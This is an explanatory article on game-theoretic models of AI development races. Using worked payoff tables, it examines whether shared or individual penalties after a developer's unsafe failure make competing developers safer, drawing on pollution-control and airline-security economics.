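# Collective and individual setbacks in AI races: when a shared penalty makes developers safer

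## What an AI race model contains and what a setback is

An AI race model describes mathematically how several developers compete to build a powerful AI system first, when each can move faster by leaving out safety work. Economists had long studied similar contests, mostly races for patents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the risk of disaster. In its model, a team that skimps on safety is more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Interest in such models has grown with the AI industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examined his proposal using a model of two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance.

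In some models, a developer whose unsafe work fails bears the loss alone, while in others every competitor bears it too.

### The basic race

In a simple example, two laboratories, Alder and Birch, race to build the same system. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100 (billions of dollars, say). During the race they also sell intermediate products in a market worth 30 in total, which they divide in proportion to their speeds. Each laboratory chooses whether to be safe or unsafe. A safe laboratory spends 5 on precautions, such as testing and outside review, and moves at normal speed. An unsafe laboratory spends nothing on precautions and moves twice as fast, but risks a failure that wipes out everything it has earned.

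These ingredients come from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The speed advantage, s, is how many times faster an unsafe developer moves than a safe one, here 2. The setback probability, p, is the chance that a developer who is always unsafe suffers a failure. In the full model, the race has many rounds and developers choose in each one whether to take precautions, so a developer who skips them half the time runs half the risk. The full model also includes the benefit of collecting the prize sooner, which the example of Alder and Birch leaves out. A race is short when the final prize outweighs the income along the way, and long when the reverse is true. Alder and Birch are in a short race, since the prize is 100 and the income is 30.

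If both laboratories are safe, each can expect half the prize and half the income, minus the cost of precautions, which is 50 + 15 − 5 = 60. If both are unsafe, each can expect 65, provided it does not fail. If Alder is unsafe and Birch is safe, Alder finishes first and, provided it does not fail, takes the whole prize and two thirds of the income, a total of 120. Birch earns the remaining third of the income, 10, and spends 5 on precautions, which leaves it with 5. Birch does not get the prize if Alder fails, as in Han and colleagues' model.

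| Alder | Birch | Alder's expected payoff | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| safe | unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| unsafe | safe | 120 × (1 − p) | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 65 × (1 − p) | 52 | 26 | 13 |

Birch's payoffs are the same with the names swapped. The numbers are only illustrative. Han and colleagues turned to modelling because they judged that there was not yet enough data on the risks. There are signs that real laboratories face the trade-off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, some of them from OpenAI, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. These resignations can't be used to estimate s or p.

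### Individual, collective and partly shared setbacks

A setback is the loss that follows when unsafe development fails. An individual setback falls only on the developer whose unsafe work failed. The setbacks in the table are individual, as are those in the two-company race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In that race, only the winner, or the winners in a tie, can suffer a setback, with a probability that depends on how often that company chose to be unsafe.

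A collective setback affects every racer when any one of them fails. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, no matter which firm pushed the technology past the point of safety.

Many losses are only partly shared. Someone who lets a bath overflow ruins their own floor and stains the ceiling of the flat below. Han and colleagues describe such cases with a sharing parameter, γ (gamma), the fraction of its payoff that a safe developer loses when a rival fails. A value of 0 gives an individual setback and a value of 1 a collective one. Suppose that Birch is safe, Alder is unsafe and p is 20%. When Alder fails, Birch keeps its full payoff of 5 if γ is 0, keeps 2.5 if γ is 0.5, and keeps nothing if γ is 1. Birch's expected payoff is therefore 5, 4.5 or 4. Alder's is 96 in every case, because Alder loses its whole payoff when it fails, whether or not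 Birch loses anything.

An externality is a harm that one party's decision imposes on others who had no say in it, such as smoke from a factory. Alder's decision to be unsafe hurts Birch in two ways. Through competition, Birch drops from 60 to 5 even if nothing goes wrong, because Alder captures the prize and most of the market. A fully shared setback then takes Birch from 5 to 4, and this further loss is the hazard externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also separates the hazard externality from the contest for the prize when it measures what drives a race.

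Researchers disagree about which kind of setback fits AI. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, an earlier research agenda, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts argued that the risk in an AI race is more individual than the risk of climate change, where every country suffers if the world misses its target. In their view, the winner of an AI race gains a large advantage, and a team that often ignores safety makes a disaster from its own product more likely. They contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which generally do not put the country that owns them at direct risk. Their argument gives good reason to think that the careless developer is more exposed than its rivals, but much less reason to think that the rivals are safe. The same paper also describes a disaster in which all teams lose the race.

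### Accidents and penalties

A setback can come from the accident itself, or someone can impose it afterwards. A restaurant that poisons its customers loses business as a direct result. An inspector may then fine the restaurant, which imposes a further individual setback. If the city closes every restaurant on the street, it imposes a collective one. In an AI race, a group penalty is a collective setback that a regulator, court, insurer or agreement imposes on all the developers.

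The distinction matters for policy because a regulator can choose how large a penalty is and who bears it, but nobody chooses how far the damage from an accident spreads. The penalty and the damage can also affect different groups. The law might punish the whole industry for an accident that harmed only the developer responsible, or punish only that developer for an accident that harmed everyone.

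Penalties for failure also differ from penalties for unsafe conduct, much as a claim for damages after a crash differs from a speeding ticket. Han and colleagues give their model a separate probability that an unsafe developer is found out in a given round and earns nothing in that round, even if no accident ever happens. The earlier agenda by Han and colleagues lists other ways of punishing unsafe conduct. Rival teams can refuse to share knowledge with an unsafe team, or spread word of its bad reputation until it struggles to recruit, though the punishing team usually does so at some loss to itself. An institution can shut the offender out of a common pool of AI knowledge and tools. All of these measures can be used before a disaster happens, but only if somebody notices the unsafe work.

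### Dominant choices, Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, the simplest way to predict what the laboratories will do with these payoffs is to look for a dominant choice, one that does better than the alternative whatever the rival does. At a setback probability of 20%, being unsafe is dominant. If Birch is safe, Alder gets 96 by being unsafe and 60 by being safe. If Birch is unsafe, Alder gets 52 by being unsafe and 5 by being safe.

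The comparison has to cover the whole race rather than only the current round. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other company does, but each unsafe round also raises the chance of a setback at the end.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. In the table, the only equilibrium at 20% is for both laboratories to be unsafe. If both are safe, either would gain 36 by switching to unsafe, and if only one is safe, it would gain 47 by switching. Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams choose a level of safety on a sliding scale, describe how a race might reach its equilibrium. One team trims its precautions a little, the others respond by trimming theirs, and this continues until no team gains by trimming further.

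When both laboratories are unsafe at 20%, each expects 52, but each would have had 60 if both had been safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a dominant choice, but both do worse by making it than if both had chosen the other way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. If Alder and Birch promised each other to be safe, the promise would not hold by itself, because each would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept it.

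### The stag hunt

If the setback probability rises to 60%, Alder now does better by being safe against a safe rival, getting 60 instead of 48, so it has no reason to break a promise that Birch is keeping. Against an unsafe rival, it still does better by being unsafe, getting 26 instead of 5. Neither choice is dominant any longer. It is an equilibrium for both laboratories to be safe, and also for both to be unsafe.

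Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer half a stag to a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. Developing safely corresponds to hunting the stag. The obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt is doubt about the other player, which a credible assurance can remove. Assurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

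The same rules can therefore produce either game, depending on how likely failure is. At a 20% chance of failure, Alder and Birch need something that changes their payoffs, while at 60% they may only need a reason to trust each other.

### Risk dominance and imitation

Nash equilibrium does not determine which of the two outcomes a stag hunt will reach. Risk dominance, a test that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed, selects the choice that does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to choose either way. At 60%, a safe laboratory averages (60 + 5) ÷ 2 = 32.5 and an unsafe one averages (48 + 26) ÷ 2 = 37, so unsafe is risk-dominant, even though both laboratories would be far better off if they were both safe. At 80%, the averages are 32.5 and 18.5, so safe is risk-dominant.

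Han and colleagues use this test because they model developers who learn by imitation. The developers (100 in the simulations) race against one another, compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better. A developer with payoff f<sub>A</sub> copies one with payoff f<sub>B</sub> with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−β(f<sub>B</sub> − f<sub>A</sub>)</sup>), where β measures how strongly payoffs guide the copying. At β = 0 the developer copies half the time, whatever the payoffs. At high β it almost always copies a more successful developer and rarely copies a less successful one. Occasionally a developer tries something different at random.

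The table shows why imitation favours the risk-dominant choice. At 60%, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only when more than about 64% of the population is safe. If everyone starts unsafe, about 64 developers in 100 must therefore switch to safety, even though imitation favours staying unsafe, before imitation begins to favour safety. If everyone starts safe, only about 36 must become unsafe before imitation leads the rest to follow. Both shifts are rare, but the second is much more likely, so over a long period the population spends most of its time unsafe. At 80%, the tipping point falls to about 18%, and imitation favours safety instead.

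Nash equilibrium and risk dominance can give different results because an outcome is a Nash equilibrium if it would last once the developers had reached it, while risk dominance depends on how easily the population gets from one outcome to the other. In the example, both laboratories choosing safe becomes an equilibrium at a setback probability of 50%, but safe becomes risk-dominant only at about 65%. Both laboratories would be better off safe than unsafe at any probability above about 8%. Under imitation, the range from about 8% to 65% is therefore the dilemma zone, where the racers would be better off if all chose safe but end up choosing unsafe.

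A model with a large population of imitators is a poor fit for an industry with a handful of leading laboratories. Risk dominance also has an interpretation that doesn't require imitation and so suits a small group better. If a laboratory cannot tell what its rival will do and considers both options equally likely, the risk-dominant choice gives it the highest expected payoff.

### The question about setbacks

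*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a loss which strikes a developer no matter who causes it can have no effect on that developer's decision. Even a very large shared disaster may therefore not restrain a race by itself, contrary to what many people expect. The disagreement goes back to the assumptions of the early models. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a disaster that hits everyone, while Han and colleagues started with one that hits only the unsafe developer and then compared the two. Does spreading the loss from one developer to all of them make any of them safer, and under what conditions?

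To work out whether a shared penalty would make developers safer in a particular race, an analyst first needs to specify who loses what in each outcome, because two models of a "collective" setback can have different payoff tables. The analyst can then solve the race between two developers and extend it to more developers, to rivals who care who wins, and to decisions made over time. Before choosing a penalty, the analyst needs to test the predictions against experiments and against industries in which one firm's accident hurt the others.

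## Specifying who loses what when one developer fails

There are several ways to make a setback collective, and they do not all have the same effect on safety. Suppose an accident at Alder would cost Alder 100 and Birch nothing. A regulator could divide the loss so that each laboratory pays 50, or leave Alder's loss at 100 and impose another 100 on Birch. It could also charge each laboratory a single 100 if either or both have an accident. If the same rule applies to accidents at Birch, dividing the loss halves what Alder saves by avoiding an accident, while adding a loss for Birch leaves Alder's saving unchanged. With a single charge, Alder's saving depends on whether Birch is safe, because an accident at Birch would trigger the charge anyway.

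### Three effects of a failure

An analyst needs to specify three amounts for each developer: what the developer loses when it fails, what its rivals lose when it fails, and what it loses when a rival fails. Alder's best response is the option that leaves Alder best off, given what Birch is doing. A loss can influence that choice only if its expected size differs between Alder's two options.

Alder's loss from its own failure depends on its own choice, since Alder can avoid that loss by being safe. If Alder cares only about its own payoff, Birch's loss from Alder's failure doesn't affect that choice, however large the loss is. It matters if Alder cares what happens to Birch, or if a court orders Alder to compensate Birch.

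If Alder would lose 100 from an accident at Birch whatever Alder did, the risk of that accident lowers Alder's expected payoff by the same amount with or without precautions, so the gap between the two stays the same. This cancellation effect also arises in decisions about when to deploy a system. However, Birch's failure may change how much Alder has left to lose. If an accident at Birch would bankrupt both laboratories, Alder would lose nothing more from an accident of its own. In that case, the more likely Birch is to fail, the less Alder gains from its own precautions.

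### Five firms and four fines

In this invented example, each of five firms can gain 10 by cutting corners. A safe firm never fails, while an unsafe one fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The firms care only about their own expected profits, and a failure costs them nothing except the fine. A regulator is choosing among four ways to impose a fine of 100.

If only the firm at fault is penalized, a firm that cuts corners loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 in expectation. This is more than the 10 it gains, so every firm acts safely, whatever the others do.

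If the regulator splits the same fine equally among the five firms instead of charging it all to the firm at fault, each pays 20 per failure. Cutting corners then adds only 0.2 × 20 = 4 to a firm's expected fines, less than the 10 it gains, so every firm does it. Each firm can then expect to pay 20 in total, 4 for its own failures and 16 for the others'. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all five would be better off if they were all safe, but none gains by becoming safe alone.

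The regulator could instead fine every firm 100 for every failure. A firm's own unsafe choice again costs it 20, so every firm is safe. A firm with four unsafe rivals would expect to pay another 80 for their failures, but it would owe that money whether or not it was safe. Fining every firm would take 500 from the industry for each failure, five times as much as fining only the firm at fault, without deterring any firm more.

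Under the last rule, if one or more firms fail, every firm pays a single fine of 100. The table shows how much being unsafe adds to a firm's own expected fine.

| Number of unsafe rivals | Fine on the firm at fault | Split fine | Repeated fine | Single fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 8.2 |

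If a firm's four rivals are all unsafe, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them fails and every firm is penalized. The firm's own choice to be unsafe adds to its losses only if it fails and none of its rivals do, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 8.2%. The expected loss of 8.2 from being unsafe is less than the gain of 10, so the firm will be unsafe too. If its rivals are all safe, the expected loss is 20 and the firm will be safe. All five firms being safe and all five being unsafe are therefore both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In the unsafe equilibrium, each firm gains 10 but has an expected loss of 67.

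A large enough fine works under any of these rules. The fine has to exceed 50 if the firm at fault pays or if every firm pays for every failure, and 250 if the fine is split. A single fine of more than 50 makes it an equilibrium for everyone to be safe, but the unsafe equilibrium disappears only when the fine exceeds about 122.

### Dividing a loss or adding to it

Economists encountered the problem of the split fine in pollution control. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, considered farms whose chemicals drain into the same water. The authorities can measure the total pollution, but they cannot tell how much came from each farm, and the total also depends on the weather. She proposed charging every farm according to the total. A farm might pay in proportion to how far pollution exceeded a target, a fixed penalty whenever it exceeded the target,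 or both.

Each farm pays the full charge, so a farm that prevents some pollution saves the full charge on that pollution and has no reason to free-ride (leave the work to others). The drawback is that the farms' total payments no longer match the damage. In the proportional version, each farm receives a subsidy for the whole reduction when pollution is below the target, so the government could pay out far more than the cleaner water is worth. Segerson followed the economist Bengt Holmström in accepting this mismatch to give each member of a group the right incentive.

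Segerson's proportional charge resembles the repeated fine, and her fixed penalty resembles the single fine. The right size for the fixed penalty depends on how much one farm's efforts reduce the chance of missing the target, which depends on what the other farms do. She calculated the penalty on the assumption that every farm does its part. All the farms doing their part is then an equilibrium, but this does not rule out a worse equilibrium like the one in the five-firm example.

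Punishing one member of a group at random has the same weakness as splitting a fine. In *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, Miceli and Segerson (2004) analysed a group with one offender whom the authorities cannot identify. They found that in a group of n people, a fine on one randomly chosen member must be n times as large as a fine on everyone to deter equally well. Among the five firms, a fine of 100 on a random firm after each failure would add 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 to the expected cost of being unsafe, the same as the split fine. Miceli and Segerson assumed that only one member of the group might offend, so their result does not cover how one firm's carelessness can weaken another's incentive to be careful.

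### Interdependent security

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, treated that problem in general terms. Their main example was airline security. An airline could screen the bags its own passengers checked in, but almost no airline screened bags arriving from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection.

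In the simplest version of the model, two airlines each decide whether to pay a cost c for screening. On any trip, an airline that does not screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a probability q of passing on a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. An airline whose plane is destroyed loses L. Screening stops every bomb an airline would have loaded itself, but none that come from the other airline. A plane can be destroyed only once, so a second bomb on it adds nothing to the loss.

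Kunreuther and Heal illustrated the model with p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. One airline's expected costs are:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | c = 185 | c + qL = 285 |
| Airline does not screen | pL = 200 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening removes the only danger and saves 200, which is more than its cost of 185. If the other airline does not screen, screening saves only 180, which is less than its cost. The difference of 20 is pqL, and it comes from trips on which both airlines would have supplied a bomb for the same plane, so screening by one airline would not save the plane.

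An airline will screen regardless of what the other does if screening costs less than pL(1 − q), here 180, and will never screen if it costs more than pL, here 200. Between these values there are two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. If screening cost 240, the airlines would face a prisoner's dilemma. Neither would screen and each would expect to lose 280, although both would be better off if they both paid the 240.

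As the number of firms grows, the way the danger spreads makes a large difference. A bomb can destroy only one plane, whereas a virus that enters a network through one computer can damage all the others. With ten firms and the same probabilities and losses, an airline whose rivals take no precautions will still pay up to 181 for its own, but the owner of a computer on an unprotected network will pay only up to 77. This second figure falls towards zero as more unprotected computers join the network. The single fine has the same structure as the network, since any failure hurts everybody. If p and q are both 0.2 and L is 100, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for a network of five computers gives the 8.2 in the table of fines.

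An AI developer that skips precautions may take a prize away from its competitor, whereas an airline that skips screening gains only the money it saves. Kunreuther and Heal's model therefore leaves out a further reason for AI developers to be unsafe. The model also assumes that firms decide separately. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that most later work kept this assumption, although in practice firms arrange their security together. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen all bags, and that members could refuse bags from airlines that did not comply.

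### Tipping from one equilibrium to the other

When there are two equilibria, a change by one or a few firms can lead all the others to change too, which economists call tipping. Suppose all five firms are unsafe under the single fine, and one becomes safe for an outside reason, such as investor pressure. Each of the other four now has three unsafe rivals instead of four, so being unsafe costs it 10.2 instead of 8.2. That is more than the 10 it gains from cutting corners, so all four become safe. If cutting corners were worth 12 instead of 10, two firms would have to change before the rest followed.

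*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the airline model to firms that differ from one another. In one example, adapted to a computer network, three firms each face a possible loss of 1,000. Without precautions, firms 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of catching a virus and spreading it, while firm 3 has a 50% chance of spreading one. Precautions cost 85 each for firms 1 and 2. Each would pay only 45 while firm 3 is unprotected, but up to 90 once firm 3 protects itself, so both then protect themselves too.

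The change can also spread one firm at a time, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. If firm 2's precautions cost 95 instead of 85, firm 3's change would at first persuade only firm 1. Once firms 1 and 3 were both protected, firm 2 would be willing to pay up to 100, so it would take precautions too.

A group of firms that can tip all the others is a critical coalition. If each firm is equally likely to pass its failures on to any of the others, the smallest critical coalition consists of the firms whose failures do the others the most harm. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) showed that this coalition is also the cheapest to win over. A regulator facing this kind of risk might therefore concentrate on one or two dangerous firms, and a small penalty might be enough. In the example of two airlines, a fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would eliminate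 the worse equilibrium, which costs each airline 95 more than the better one.

Tipping cannot make firms safe under the split fine, because being unsafe is dominant there and a firm gains by cutting corners even if all its rivals are safe. Tipping requires that firms gain more from precautions when others take them. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, found that a condition of this kind, known as increasing differences, is sufficient for tipping. The condition holds for the single fine, where the saving from being safe rises from 8.2 to 20 as the other firms become safe. In the extreme case of a weakest-link risk, a developer gains nothing from extra care unless it is the least careful.

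With other shared risks, one party's precautions weaken the others' reasons to take them. A person has a strong reason to be vaccinated against a disease that spreads only between people if nobody else has been, but no reason if everyone else has. Kunreuther and Heal showed that in this situation some people will choose vaccination and others will not, even if they are all alike. An analyst therefore cannot assume that one developer's precautions will encourage its rivals to take precautions too.

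### Independent and common failures

Kunreuther and Heal treated failures as independent. AI developers might fail together, for example if they all relied on the same faulty safety test. Suppose the five firms share a hidden flaw that has a 0.2 probability of making every unsafe firm fail at once.

This does not change the expected cost of being unsafe under the fine on the firm at fault, the split fine or the repeated fine. Under the single fine, however, a firm with at least one unsafe rival no longer raises its expected fine by being unsafe too. If the flaw causes a failure, the rival's failure already triggers the fine, and otherwise nobody fails. A firm will choose to be safe only if all four of its rivals are safe.

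The two equilibria are the same as before, but moving from the unsafe one to the safe one is now much harder. One firm can tip the other four when failures are independent, but when failures are common, four firms have to become safe before the fifth has any reason to follow. A single shared loss is therefore a weak safeguard in an industry where all firms are likely to make the same mistake, even if each would suffer badly from it.

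### Fixed sums and shares of a payoff

The fines in the example are fixed sums, but a firm cannot lose more than it has. If each of the five firms had only 100, the repeated fine would bankrupt them all at the first failure, and they would have nothing left to pay for any further failures. It would then work like the single fine, and all five firms might be unsafe. Bankruptcy can turn a penalty that deters every firm into one that deters a firm only if enough of its rivals are safe.

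Models of AI races usually describe the loss as a share of a developer's payoff. In Han and colleagues' model, the sharing parameter γ affects only a safe developer's payoff against an unsafe rival, which it multiplies by 1 − γp. An unsafe developer loses nothing when a rival fails. Raising γ therefore only lowers the payoff of a safe developer racing an unsafe one.

Different assumptions would reverse the effect. In the Alder and Birch example, with a setback probability of 20% and Birch unsafe, Alder gains 47 by being unsafe if setbacks are individual. If γ is 1, Alder's payoff from being safe falls from 5 to 4 and its gain from being unsafe rises to 48, so sharing the loss gives it slightly more reason to be unsafe.

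Now suppose, going beyond Han and colleagues' model, that Birch's failure would also wipe out an unsafe Alder. If the failures are independent, Alder's payoff from being unsafe is 65 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41.6, and the difference falls to 37.6. Sharing the loss now gives Alder less reason to be unsafe, because an unsafe Alder has more to lose than a safe one. If Birch's failure instead cost Alder a fixed sum of 5, even when Alder had failed too, both of Alder's payoffs would fall by 1 and the difference would stay at 47. All three versions are collective setbacks, but they affect Alder's incentive differently. None of them is enough to make Alder safe at this probability of failure.

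Models also differ in which developers can cause a setback. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes Armstrong and colleagues' model as one in which the likelihood of a disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. A careless team can therefore cause a disaster only if it wins, though it is also harmed if another team wins and causes one.

In the race run by players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and by AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, only a winner risks a setback. A company that finishes behind keeps its income, however unsafe it has been, and being unsafe earns 1.4 more per round than being safe. A company with no chance of catching up therefore gains nothing by being safe. Extending the winner's setback to both companies would not change this. The trailing company would lose its income whenever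 the winner failed, but its own precautions could not prevent that failure, so it would still expect to earn more by being unsafe.

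## Solving the race between two developers

Han and colleagues compared individual and collective setbacks by solving the same race for different values of the sharing parameter, γ. They state in their abstract that their results are robust to this change. Their equations support this for a short race, where sharing the setback has almost no effect, but in a long race sharing makes unsafe development more common. Both findings depend on how failures combine and who gets the prize after a failure, and they reverse under other reasonable assumptions.

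### Strategies and payoffs

A race takes W rounds at normal speed. In each round the developers divide an income of b, and taking precautions costs a developer c. The first to finish wins a prize of B. Each developer follows one of three strategies. An always-safe developer takes precautions in every round, and an always-unsafe one never does. A conditionally safe developer takes precautions in the first round and then copies its rival's previous choice, which game theorists call tit for tat. Han and colleagues included this strategy because a developer that would prefer to be safe may still cut corners to avoid falling behind.

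The usual values are b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If unsafe developers never get caught, two safe developers each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round. A safe developer with an unsafe rival gets 1/2.5 of the market, worth 1.6, and earns 0.6 after paying for precautions. The rival earns 2.4. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each.

Han and colleagues compare strategies by their average payoff per round. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize, which adds B/(2W) to each developer's average. An unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, so winning the whole prize adds sB/W to its average. With no detection, the payoffs are as follows.

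| Developer | Rival | Income per round | Prize per round | Fraction kept after setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | always safe | 1 | B/(2W) | 1 |
| always safe | always unsafe | 0.6 | 0 | 1 − γp |
| always unsafe | always safe | 2.4 | sB/W | 1 − p |
| always unsafe | always unsafe | 2 | sB/(2W) | 1 − p |
| conditionally safe | always unsafe | about 2 | 0 | 1 − γp |
| always unsafe | conditionally safe | about 2 | sB/W | 1 − p |

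Conditionally safe developers do as well as always-safe ones when they race each other or an always-safe rival, because nobody makes the first unsafe move. Against an always-unsafe rival, they are safe in the first round and unsafe after that, so in a race of many rounds both sides average about 2.

### The short race

In a short race, the prize is so large that the income per round hardly matters. If both developers are always safe, each averages B/(2W) per round. If both are always unsafe, each averages (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round. Both therefore do better when they are both safe than when they are both unsafe if 1 > (1 − p)s, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s.

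Safety is risk-dominant when its payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe one add up to more than the corresponding payoffs for being unsafe. A safe developer earns B/(2W) against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)sB/W against a safe rival and (1 − p)sB/(2W) against an unsafe one, a total of (1 − p) × 3sB/(2W). The safe total is larger when 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

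With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which divide the short race into three zones. Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone. There, the developers do best if all are unsafe, and imitation leads them to be unsafe. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, they do best if all are safe, and imitation favours safety. The dilemma zone lies between the two. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation in a short race helps only in the dilemma zone, and that enforcing safety in the innovation zone would make the developers worse off.

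The same payoffs also determine which kind of game the developers are playing, although Han and colleagues do not report this. It is an equilibrium for both developers to be unsafe at any setback probability below 1, because a developer that switches to safety has no chance of winning the prize. Both being safe is also an equilibrium once p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), here 0.67. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67 and a stag hunt above 0.67.

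Conditional safety does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer loses ground in the first round and then moves at the same speed as its rival, so it never catches up. Its threshold is therefore the same as the always-safe developer's.

An earlier version of the same study, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), simulated a population of 100 developers with s = 1.5. At a setback probability of 0.75, just inside the dilemma zone, the whole population followed the always-unsafe strategy 81% of the time. At 0.9, that figure fell to 0%, and the population split its time equally between the always-safe and conditionally safe strategies. Unsafe developers had a 50% chance of being found out in each round, but they then lost only that round's income, with no effect on the prize.

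A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds and brings them closer together. At s = 3, the dilemma zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89. Unsafe development occurs over a wider range of risks, but the developers themselves gain from it over more of that range.

Much of this gain comes from averaging payoffs over the rounds a developer uses. The Alder and Birch example leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner, and its dilemma zone covered setback probabilities from about 8% to 65%. For the same speed advantage of 2, Han and colleagues' short-race formulas give 50% to 83%. Averaging makes sense if a developer that finishes early can use the saved time just as profitably, or if a delayed prize loses value in proportion to the delay. If only the total prize matters, all safe is better than all unsafe at any setback probability above zero, and safety becomes risk-dominant at 67% whatever the speed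 advantage. A short race then has no innovation zone, which removes the case against enforcing safety in such a race.

### Why sharing hardly matters in a short race

Neither short-race threshold contains γ, because a safe developer that loses the race has almost no payoff left for a shared setback to remove. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, in which two safe developers average 51 each per round. If one becomes unsafe, the other's average drops to 0.6 even without a setback, so a fully shared setback can reduce it by at most 0.6.

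With these numbers and no detection, always-safe play is risk-dominant above 0.775 if setbacks are individual and above 0.777 if they are collective. The short-race formulas, which ignore income earned during the race, give the same threshold for both.

In this model, even an individual setback (γ = 0) harms the safe developer, because nobody gets the prize when an unsafe leader fails. Sharing the setback does not add to the loss of the prize.

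### The long race

In a long race, the prize adds almost nothing to the average payoff, so only the income per round matters. Two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, so the safe pair earns more only when p exceeds 0.5.

An always-safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6(1 − γp) against an unsafe one. An always-unsafe developer earns 2.4(1 − p) and 2(1 − p). Safety is risk-dominant when

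1 + 0.6(1 − γp) > 4.4(1 − p), or p > 2.8/(4.4 − 0.6γ).

A conditionally safe developer earns 1 against its own kind and 2(1 − γp) against an unsafe rival, while the unsafe rival earns 2(1 − p) against either. Conditional safety is therefore risk-dominant when

1 + 2(1 − γp) > 4(1 − p), or p > 1/(4 − 2γ).

| Sharing parameter, γ | All safe is better above | Always safe is risk-dominant above | Conditionally safe is risk-dominant above |
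|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Both risk-dominance thresholds rise with γ, so sharing the setback makes safe play less common. Sharing lowers careful developers' earnings without raising those of careless developers, so careless developers look more successful by comparison to imitators.

Sharing setbacks also changes the equilibria. Suppose a developer expects its rival to be unsafe throughout a long race. If setbacks are individual, it earns 0.6 by always being safe and 2(1 − p) by being unsafe, so being safe is better once p exceeds 0.7. If setbacks are collective, it earns 0.6(1 − p) by being safe and 2(1 − p) by being unsafe, so being unsafe is better however likely the disaster is. This is a form of the cancellation effect, because the developer's own carelessness doesn't make the disaster more likely.

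Not every model of a shared disaster has this feature. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can adjust their speeds at every moment, and they are more inclined to slow down when the risk of a shared disaster is higher. According to the summary of this result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

Han and colleagues' thresholds apply to very short and very long races. The full matrix also gives thresholds for races in between, such as one of 2,500 rounds, where a prize of 10,000 is worth as much per round as the market. The figures below assume no detection.

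| Length of race | All safe is better above | Always safe, individual | Always safe, collective | Conditionally safe, individual | Conditionally safe, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 2,500 rounds | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| very long | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Sharing matters more as the race gets longer, because a developer that falls behind still has more of its total earnings to lose.

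### A dilemma in the opposite direction

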